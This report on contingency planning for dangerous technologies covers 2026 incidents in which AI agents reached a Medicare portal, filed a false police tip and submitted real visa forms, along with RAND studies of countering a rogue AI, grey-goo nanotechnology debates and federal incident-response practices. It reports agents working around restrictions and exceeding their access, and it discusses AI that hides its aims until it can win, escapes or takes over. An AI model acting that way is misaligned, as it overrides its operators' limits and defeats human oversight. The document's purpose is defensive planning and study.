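An incident in 2026 shows how long detection and decision can take when an AI system does something it shouldn't. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

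Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, using emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

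| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to a record of it by OpenAI's security team | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to confirmation of the weakness | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From confirmation to word reaching the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

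OpenAI took more than half of the 92 days to detect the break-in, which it found only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face incident in July. The next 29 days of delay were largely OpenAI's choice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says that it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It then emailed an inbox for public tips. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived.

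The delay did little damage because the break-in didn't grow. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications minor, though he also called the incident "completely unacceptable". A harm that doubled every week would have doubled thirteen times in those 92 days and become about 8,000 times as large.

The other incident was in Philadelphia. On 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and had never been forwarded to them. An ordinary precaution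 against spam had therefore contained the failure months before anyone detected it.

Detection can take even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, which found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, was discovered only after the company identified the missing ones in August, at least six months after the incident.

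The incidents behind these delays were minor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the form-filling and similar cases as "minimal". People would probably notice a harm that was large from the start, such as emptied bank accounts, much sooner, so these delays reveal little about that kind of emergency. But a harm that grows by doubling is also minor at first, and to have all the available time to respond, people must catch it while it still seems no more serious than a junk tip on a website.

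Companies can probably do better. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe. A company that ran such a search continuously might detect incidents within hours or days. Australia plans to penalise AI companies that do not notify it of cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", which might shorten the wait after detection.

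Deciding how to respond also takes time, even with perfect detection. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss what to do and recommend a response. If the harm from an attack doubled every hour, it would grow eightfold during a three-hour meeting.

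Gruetzemacher thinks that some AI failures could happen too fast for people to decide how to respond, and recommends automatic *circuit-breakers* for accidental ones. Stock exchanges use something similar to halt trading, and nuclear plants to shut down a reactor. An automatic device cuts the decision time to almost zero but produces some false alarms, so it needs to be easy to reset. Against an AI that deliberately resists control, however, Gruetzemacher prefers increasingly severe measures that people authorise one by one, because the AI would adapt to whatever they did. The response would then be slower, even though such an AI may well act faster than an accidental failure would unfold.

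### Failures that allow no second attempt

Relying on response has a further problem when humanity could not recover from the failure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, observed that people's attitudes to risk come from trial and error with disasters that have happened many times, such as epidemics. Humanity survived them all and could do better next time. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Bostrom concluded that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for such risks, because nobody would be in a position to learn from the mistake. If so, Wildavsky's preference for learning from error does not apply to them.

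Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI apply the argument to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can study weak AI systems and correct their faults for as long as they like, but their methods must work on the first system able to overpower humanity, which will differ from everything they have tested. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. A superintelligent AI would also have a reason to behave well until it was sure of winning. If it did, people would detect the failure only when it had reached *N*∗, with no time left to respond.

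Bostrom's argument about learning after a catastrophe is sound, and it rules out a plan that needs a real catastrophe to expose its faults. But it does not show that people can't stop a catastrophe halfway. A plan for an engineered virus could work the first time anyone used it, especially if health services had practised on ordinary outbreaks. The Future of Humanity Institute's brief, which Bostrom wrote with six others, repeats that people cannot rely on trial and error with such technologies, but it also calls for a better ability to respond, such as early-detection monitoring for new pathogens and general-purpose vaccines.

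Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further premise, that a hostile superintelligence would win before anyone could respond. Skeptics often reply that smaller incidents are likely to come first and serve as warnings. The incidents of 2026 give this reply some support. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to look. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such misbehaviour less likely, and the Australian government set up a taskforce and announced a new regulator.

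The value of these warnings depends on whether the dangerous system will fail in the same way as the harmless ones. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Developers who correct this behaviour learn something useful about carelessness, but perhaps not much about a model that conceals its aims. The incidents are also somewhat discouraging about detection, since the companies took weeks or months to find evidence that was in their own records.

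Another reply is that the harm may build gradually. Gruetzemacher's examples of accidental loss of control include a society that depends on AI for so long that its people lose essential skills or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. This might take decades, but the formula treats *N*∗ as fixed, and here it would fall. A country can switch off the AI that runs its power grid while it still employs people who know how to run the grid by hand. After they retire, the same AI is beyond control even though it hasn't grown. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, and a contingency plan is awkward to apply because no single event stands out as a trigger.

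A third reply is that people could make the world harder to take over. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper arguing that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure even against a superintelligence. These safeguards would rest on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. For example, people at a power station could keep a means of shutting it down by hand. The essay points out that such defences would also work against a person or company using an obedient AI to seize power. Gruetzemacher distinguishes losses of control where regaining it is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", and hopes that better engineering can move cases from the second group to the first.

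Hardening raises *N*∗, which by itself adds few doublings, but closing off routes of attack may also lengthen *d*, which would help much more. It is very hard to say whether this would be enough against an AI more capable than the engineers, because they would have to secure nearly every important route and the AI might need only one they had missed.

### Last-resort measures

If an AI escaped control and spread around the world, governments would have few good options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Michael Vermeer, RAND, 2025) assumes that such an AI presents an imminent and catastrophic danger, and assesses three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

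The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to produce electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings shield the equipment inside them to varying degrees, and the only real test would be to set off the explosions. Covering a large area would take many of them. The pulses could wreck the power and communications that people would need to survive and to fight the AI, while an AI with shielded machines or stored copies might recover. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option.

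The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. But engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and it has few, if any, central points to switch off. Interfering with the systems that direct its traffic might work for a while, but would require control over many organisations, some of them outside the United States, and a capable AI might find ways around the disruption. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole network in time to help. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and industry. A shutdown would also only confine the AI, so people would still have to organise its removal, and do so without the internet.

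Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to succeed, though still highly speculative. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while another would search for its copies and delete them. These tools should do less damage than the other two measures, and the second kind would have an advantage if governments gave it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. However, the second kind would have to be strong enough to defeat the rogue AI and still obey people, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. If so, defenders might end up with two AI systems out of control.

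Vermeer concludes from this that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is extremely important. People who want to restrict AI research can reasonably cite the last conclusion, though it doesn't favor restriction over other ways of preventing a crisis. Vermeer mentions proposals to stop AI development, to do safety research, and to use some AI systems to guard others, but does not say which is best.

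The assessment is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer expects to be better wherever people can identify specific targets. Its pessimistic conclusion therefore applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide, not to the first hours of an escape. In practice, it is probably too late to respond to a rogue AI once its copies are running in more places than anyone can find and switch off.

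This makes early action far more valuable than anything governments could do later. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), advises AI developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. But someone has to be willing to use them, and an official who only suspects that an AI has escaped will hesitate to cut the power to a region whose hospitals depend on it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends strengthening power, food and medicine supplies in advance, because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that people can survive it.

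## What was proposed for molecular nanotechnology?

Writers had feared self-copying machines for decades, but the argument over molecular ones began in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, a book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. It described "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build things by putting molecules in place. An assembler with the right program could build another assembler. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind could out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists call this the "grey goo" problem.

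Drexler expected harmful replicators to be a danger for some time before defences against them existed. The replicators would be far simpler to design than anything able to stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, and engineers would need assemblers before they could build the defences.

He did not think a ban could close this gap. Besides the usual objection that the research would move to less scrupulous countries, he gave two reasons specific to the technology. Biochemistry leads to it in small, profitable steps, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw a line, and inspectors could not find microscopic machines the way they can find nuclear reactors. He did accept "selective, intelligently targeted delay" while people prepared, and most of his proposals concern how to use that time.

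### Sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler's *sealed assembler laboratory* is a thumb-sized computer accessory. The work space at its centre is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. It is surrounded by sensors, a strong shell, a small charge of metal and oxidiser, a layer of insulation, a thick shell of diamond composite and more sensors. If anything breaks through a sensor layer, the charge ignites and heats the contents beyond the melting point of any substance, while the diamond shell contains the pressure. Only information can get out, so a researcher could build even a voracious replicator inside and watch it work.

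*Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler and two co-authors, explains why such a small box might be enough. To a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall several kilometres thick to a person.

Outside the laboratories, people would use "limited assemblers", which would make only approved products and could copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Once a design from the laboratory had passed a public safety review, limited assemblers could make it. Drexler hoped that cheap, plentiful products would leave people with little reason to steal or develop an unrestricted assembler.

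The sealed laboratory is a safeguard, because it lets dangerous research continue in a safer form. Its explosive charge, triggered by a broken sensor, is a very small contingency plan. The scheme also needs a preventive restriction, since it works only if nobody is allowed to keep a freely programmable assembler elsewhere. Because information can leave the laboratory, so can the blueprint of a dangerous replicator, and anyone with an unrestricted assembler could use it to build the replicator. Drexler suggested destroying the records of how engineers made the first assemblers, but he conceded that this would only delay an independent effort.

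He therefore wanted an *active shield* as permanent protection. This would be a population of tiny machines that patrol the environment like white blood cells and destroy dangerous replicators. Engineers and hobbyists would develop it through a game in sealed laboratories, with some designing threats and others designing shields. They would then test the best shields in Earth-like environments in space.

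Drexler argued that a shield could work because living things have held off bacteria and viruses through a billion years of competition, although he admitted that they have often failed. He added that defenders can stockpile machines and prepare positions in advance, while an attacker has to gather resources in secret. Finally, he imagined automated engineering systems that could put a million years of human design work into the shield in one year. This last argument is by far the weakest, because it assumes that only the defenders have such systems.

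An active shield is mostly a contingency plan, since people build it beforehand and it attacks only when it finds a dangerous replicator. Like a circuit-breaker, it would act without waiting for anyone to decide. But Drexler wanted it to stop every physically possible threat, including those nobody had thought of, which is closer to resilience than to an ordinary contingency plan. Building it would also require a great deal of countermeasure research, because people would breed dangerous replicators to practise on.

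### Joy's relinquishment and Freitas's reply

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* for giving up some research altogether, which he called "relinquishment". According to the legal scholar Glenn Reynolds's summary of the essay in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), Joy feared above all that intelligent machines would compete with people and drive them to extinction, and he was willing to forgo some research even if it could have saved lives. In this report's terms, relinquishment is a preventive restriction that researchers impose on themselves. Reynolds argues that it would have to become a compulsory ban to have any effect.

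The same month, Robert Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out how fast grey goo could spread. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calls the eating of the whole living environment "ecophagy". He estimated that the simplest machine able to do it would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed the machines down, a single one could turn all living things on Earth, which weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, into copies and sludge in about two hours.

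Several things would slow the self-copying machines down. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the globe, though an attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites. Some designs would run short of sulphur, which could make copying up to 41 times slower. Freitas found that heat was the most important limit.

Breaking up living matter and rebuilding it as machinery takes energy, which ends up as waste heat. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that the chemistry would give off about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, unless engineers had designed the process to save energy. That is roughly five times what a kilogram of wood releases when it burns. If the machines work too fast, they heat the planet until the living matter they consume boils or burns.

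To calculate the limit, Freitas balanced the heat that the Earth gains against the heat that it radiates into space. The shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the machines finish off the living world, is

t = E / (kT⁴ − S).

*E* is the waste heat, 100 megajoules times 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or 5 × 10²³ joules. *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, and *kT*⁴ is the power the Earth radiates at that temperature, with *k* equal to 2.8 × 10⁷. *S* is the power of the incoming sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. In this simple model without greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the surface at 281 kelvins. If the machines warm it by 4 degrees, to 285, the denominator is about 10¹⁶ watts, and *t* is 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

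The same calculation for other temperatures and energy costs gives these times for the last doubling:

| Surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 degrees of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19 degrees of warming) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

Fast replicators are easy to detect because they are hot, so any that escape notice have to be slow. Freitas thought climate scientists could immediately detect about 4 degrees of warming. Replicators slow enough to cause less warming than that would take years to consume the world's living matter, and they would also have to outpace its regrowth, which could replace between 0.4% and 10% of it each year.

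Heat also slows the growth from exponential to linear. Suppose the machines double freely until the surface reaches 300 kelvins and then hold it there. They reach that limit when they have converted only 0.001% of living matter, with about 17 doublings still to go. From then on they can give off only a fixed amount of heat per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The last takes about four months, and all 17 together take about seven months. The response-window formula, which assumes a constant doubling time, gives less than half an hour for the same doublings.

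### The case that leaves hours

Freitas also examined machines that could grow without consuming living things. Some might use methane under the sea floor. Others might grow on bare rock, but even under ideal conditions they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all life on Earth. He thought sampling and temperature measurements would reveal both kinds early.

"Grey dust" is more worrying. These machines would float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight, and in sufficient numbers they would block out the sun. Freitas estimated that the smallest workable kind would copy itself about every 46 minutes. Starting from a single machine, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, about when existing instruments would detect it, and nearly all of it after 2 days, leaving 3.5 hours of warning. Better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth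 of their final mass, but by the same arithmetic this would give only about 14 hours of warning.

Freitas proposed covering the entire planet with an extremely fine net. Defensive machines would carry it up in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites, about one per town, and it would sink through the atmosphere and filter out the dust in about 24 hours, which is longer than the warning time. Freitas still called the case manageable because the dust could no longer grow exponentially once it had blocked the sun, and it would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. The defenders could therefore catch up, but early detection would do little good unless the loads were already stockpiled in a million towns.

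Freitas therefore made three recommendations. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage for their own materials and copy themselves, with exemptions for computer simulations and for biological research, which had its own rules. He wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. He also wanted governments to start a long research programme on countermeasures, leading eventually to defensive machines.

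The moratorium is a preventive restriction, but it is far narrower than Joy's and would not restrict most nanotechnologists. The satellites would trigger a contingency plan, and the research programme would supply the response. The moratorium would stop only laboratories that obey the law, and surveillance would cover the rest.

### The objections of May 2000

Within weeks, the programmer Hal Finney praised the calculations but criticized the conclusion in a mailing list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). Finney thought it absurd that goo would take 20 months in order to keep global warming below 4 degrees, since people would notice the loss of New York first. This objection supports Freitas's case, because the warning would come sooner.

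Finney's point about efficiency weakens Freitas's estimate more. The times are proportional to the energy required, and Freitas's own figure for plant growth in nature is 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, so he was assuming that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months shrink to three weeks. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in principle, though nobody knows how to design such a machine. Freitas had anticipated the objection, arguing that machines able to digest every kind of living tissue would be complicated and probably inefficient.

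Another problem with the figures makes the warning time even shorter. Freitas calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules, only a fifth of the waste heat in his formula. Machines that lived on biomass alone couldn't give off more heat than that, so they could finish in about a fifth of the time without making the planet any hotter. The 20 months would become about four, and the seven months about six weeks.

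Finney also complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as almost easy. To protect plants and animals from a deliberate attack, Freitas had imagined 10²¹ microscopic monitors visiting each of their cells about once a year. Finney replied that this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone built it. Freitas's paper compares very advanced defenders with rather primitive attackers, whereas in Drexler's dangerous interval the attackers would be more advanced than the defenders.

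Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), replying the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed with Finney and added that hostile machines would try to avoid the nets. They could probably detect any sentries that could detect them, and hide. People can't reliably secure their own computers, where they can inspect every byte, so he doubted that they could defend against hostile machines in the physical world. He also thought that nations would be fighting with nanotechnology-built jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons long before anyone could make grey goo.

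Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligent AI, opposed the moratorium and preferred voluntary guidelines. He feared that asking for a moratorium so early would cause a media storm and lead to a ban on all nanotechnology.

### Guidelines, moratorium or military secrecy

The Foresight Institute was already drafting such guidelines. Freitas and Merkle, who both took part, describe the result in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The main rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can ensure this by making the machine depend on a "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or on instructions that someone has to keep broadcasting to it. They should also encrypt the machine's blueprint so that any copying error turns all of it into nonsense, which prevents the machine from evolving.

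Almost all of these proposals are safeguards. The guidelines recommend that developers who ignore them lose access to technology and markets and that insurers offer discounts to those who comply, but they contain no plan for a replicator that is already loose. The physicist Freeman Dyson considered them "a bit too cautious" and noted that people could relax them later.

By early 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, was calling for a moratorium. Its immediate target was the commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as ultrafine particles, rather than self-copying machines, although the public debate often conflated the two. Reynolds reports that one proponent admitted a moratorium was useful for getting attention. He also cites a Greenpeace-commissioned study in which researchers at Imperial College London called a moratorium "unpractical and probably damaging" but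 warned that one might come anyway if the industry failed to regulate itself.

Reynolds compared three policies. He thought prohibition would fail because nobody could define the forbidden research without including much of biotechnology and chip-making, laboratories could hide the small and often home-made microscopes involved, and officials would have to approve a huge amount of harmless work. A ban would also have to be perfect, because one that stopped 99.999% of the research would still leave a few rogue states with the technology and everyone else without countermeasures.

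Making the research a military secret would avoid that helplessness, but Reynolds expected it to produce less reliable machines and to keep medical benefits from the public. He illustrated the absurdities of secrecy with a case from 1953, when a former atomic scientist asked the US Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to store some of his own calculations. The request caused turmoil in the government because he had no security clearance, so it was illegal for him to possess what he had just worked out.

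Reynolds preferred modest regulation with open civilian research, similar to how genetic engineering was regulated. In 1974 biologists called for a pause in certain experiments, and they generally observed it until they met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on safety rules. The rules became official for government-funded work in the United States, and regulators loosened them as the dangers proved smaller than expected. Reynolds saw the Foresight guidelines as a promising start on a similar approach for nanotechnology.

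Reynolds's argument about perfection also applies to voluntary guidelines, since a rogue state that would ignore a ban would ignore them too, and he thought the real problem was abuse rather than accident. Against such a state, open research does better than a ban only if somebody uses it to build defences, and neither the guidelines nor his preferred policy requires anyone to do so. Asilomar also began with a moratorium. It was narrow and temporary, and researchers accepted it because they had proposed it themselves, which makes it more like Freitas's recommendation than Reynolds's account might suggest.

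In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defences against them. Freitas and Merkle report that the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible as a way of making materials and devices.

### Factories without free-living machines

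In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that the industry would never need the machines people feared. Freitas (2006) quotes their paper at length in *Molecular Manufacturing*. Drexler and Phoenix proposed *nanofactories*, in which tiny fabricators stay fixed in place like machine tools and assemble products from prepared chemicals. A nanofactory can make the parts for another nanofactory, so production can still grow exponentially. But it can't move about, live off natural materials or mutate, and a fabricator removed from it is inert.

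Phoenix's centre listed five features that grey goo would have to combine in one very small package: movement, a protective shell, a complete set of blueprints with a computer to read them, the digestion of random chemicals, and fabrication. A nanofactory does not need several of these. The centre concluded that nobody could make grey goo by accident, and that designing it deliberately would be very difficult and bring little gain.

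This removes much of the problem that the sealed laboratory was meant to solve, but the active shield might still be needed because a vandal or blackmailer might try to build a dangerous self-replicating machine. It also makes a ban easier to write. In 1986 Drexler saw no natural line at which to stop the research, but in 2004 he and Phoenix drew one, saying that people "can and should" prohibit anything resembling such a machine. Reynolds's problem of how to define what is banned mostly disappears if the law covers only machines that forage and copy themselves in the open, although they would be just as easy to hide.

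Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about ordinary weapons. A factory that can quickly build more factories can produce enormous numbers of drones or missiles, and they thought this problem should be handled through arms control. Infrared satellites and microscopic sentries would not help much against these weapons.

### NanoShield

In 2006 Freitas and Michael Vassar drafted NanoShield, a proposal for a worldwide system to detect and destroy outbreaks of self-copying machines. They wrote it for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. In his 2006 essay, Freitas compared the response to nanotechnology accidents with firefighting, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers to sprinklers, local fire brigades and fleets of aircraft for forest fires.

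A shield against grey goo would lack the practice that fire brigades get. Fire brigades are good at their work because they have put out many small fires, and because fires aren't designed to deceive them. The shield would have been tested only in sealed laboratories, against threats that its own designers had imagined.

Joy had objected to Drexler's shield on other grounds, fearing in *Wired* that it might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world it was supposed to protect. Later in 2000, in reply to Freitas, he called such a defence "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. The shield's mistakes would be harder to undo than a circuit-breaker's, because people couldn't easily restore a forest that it had destroyed. Control of the shield is another difficulty. Drexler had warned that governments could fill the environment with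 microscopic surveillance devices, and a network that inspects every living cell would consist of such devices, whatever its purpose.

Freitas answered that blocking work on defences would guarantee that any attack succeeded. By late 2003 Joy had moved some way towards this view, saying that the technologies "won't stop themselves" and that the "good guys" needed a head start. But Freitas's answer doesn't resolve Finney's objection about timing. NanoShield could protect the world only after engineers had mastered a technology more advanced than the threat, so it would give no protection during the interval that worried Drexler.

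### Planning for a machine that does not exist

Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and scientists have never agreed on whether either could be built. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reviewed the dispute in about 2015 and found no generally accepted proof or refutation. The Royal Society in London had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. In the study that Congress had asked for, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them to predict what real systems could do.

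Parts of the technology exist. Chemists can fold DNA into chosen shapes, and physicists have moved single atoms with the tip of a microscope. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard, and he doubted that soft structures such as folded DNA would lead to the hard machinery Drexler described. At the time of the review, nobody was running a focused programme to build a nanofactory. One of the few organisations devoted to the subject, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, had an income of $2,194 in 2013.

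A plan made under these conditions can specify whatever follows from physics. Any machine that converts matter gives off heat, so infrared monitoring makes sense whatever the machine's design. Planners can also define the class of machine to prohibit, write rules for safe designs and decide which authority investigates a hot spot. All of this is cheap, and the satellites Freitas proposed could have been built with the technology of 2000.

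Planners cannot specify how long they would have. The time would be months with the energy requirement that Freitas assumed, but hours, a thousand times shorter, with the one that Drexler thought possible in principle. A plan that suits one would be useless for the other. Planners also cannot stockpile the net and the microscopic sentries, because both are products of the same unbuilt technology, so that part of the plan is a research programme for later.

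The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that anyone following the field closely was very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed the technology in secret. If they are right, the sensible thing to agree on now is which event should start the defence research, such as the first time a machine builds a working copy of itself from simple chemicals.

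## What does a contingency plan for advanced AI contain?

AI agents are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. Unlike Drexler's assemblers, they exist and have already had accidents, so planners can be much more specific about them. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The most detailed public template is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes technical standards for American industry, and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps to defend civilian networks.

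The agencies wrote ten voluntary practices, which fall into five stages, for companies that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they were thinking particularly of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies call these very capable agents "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, which here includes systems that companies run today.

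| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check the monitors and protect them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the unwanted activity and shut it down. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume. |
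| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

A company still has to turn this list into a plan. Most of practice 1 consists of safeguards. For example, developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, and should expect it to find any weakness they leave. The contingency plan itself begins with two other items in the same practice: a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, and a means of stopping an agent quickly.

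### Which failures the plan is for

NIST, NSA and CISA plan for one kind of failure, the *control incident*, which they define as an agent's uninstructed actions compromising the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or keep people in charge. If an attacker directed the agent, for instance by hiding commands in a web page it reads, the agencies treat the action as instructed and look for the main cause elsewhere. A control incident doesn't need a victim outside the company. A *control near-miss* is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one.

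*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies the definition to a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the real form, so Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident. The agencies count implicit policies as well as explicit ones, so a company can't excuse such a case by pointing out that no rule mentioned the real website. If the model had found the real form but submitted nothing, the episode might have been a near-miss.

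Two companies could count identical accidents differently, because the definition of a control incident is not fully settled. In a press release four days after the practices came out, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside the user's intent. That description would cover an agent that a hacker had hijacked, which the definition in the practices does not. It might not cover an agent that switched off its own monitor inside a sealed test, although the definition does.

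The NSA's examples are agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data or exploit a weakness to break into a system. The practices add examples that have little to do with hacking, such as operating machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early American proposal by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, had a wider scope. It examined how well the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: a powerful AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals such a system, or users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its approach came from fields like counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where people prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will arrive. Only the escape would be a control incident, since people instruct the model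 in the other two emergencies, which need separate plans.

Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the US president's new Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity, and in the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days from mid-October to recommend how the government should handle these issues.

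### Indicators and a severity scale

An indicator is something a monitor can look for, such as a connection to an address that the agent has no reason to visit. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to set clear indicators in advance. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found in July 2025 that experts did not agree on the best warning signs, or even on which abilities could lead to a loss of control. It also warned that a model may behave differently in testing and in use. An indicator that works in the laboratory may therefore miss the same behaviour after release.

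Companies also disagree with their critics about who should monitor AI models. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because there is so much data to read. Anthropic's search for earlier incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would take one person about 77 years to read at one a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The agencies nevertheless caution against relying on AI monitors alone. It would be sensible to have AI systems sort the records and people check a sample, and to add a few simple alarms that don't depend on any model's judgement, such as a log that records every network connection.

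A plan also needs a severity scale, so that staff don't respond to a baseless tip and an escaped model in the same way. The agencies ask each company to create its own. They name two factors, what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, but list common severity scores as future work. Until those exist, companies may rate the same incident differently.

Here is an invented scale for a company that tests agents. It also shows how severity connects with the next parts of a plan.

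| Level | What people or monitors observe | Who decides | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network blocks an agent's attempt to reach a forbidden address | Nobody, because the response is automatic | Stop the run and save the logs |
| 2 | An agent gets round a control inside the company's own systems | The engineer on duty | Stop all agents in the project and cancel any passwords they could have seen |
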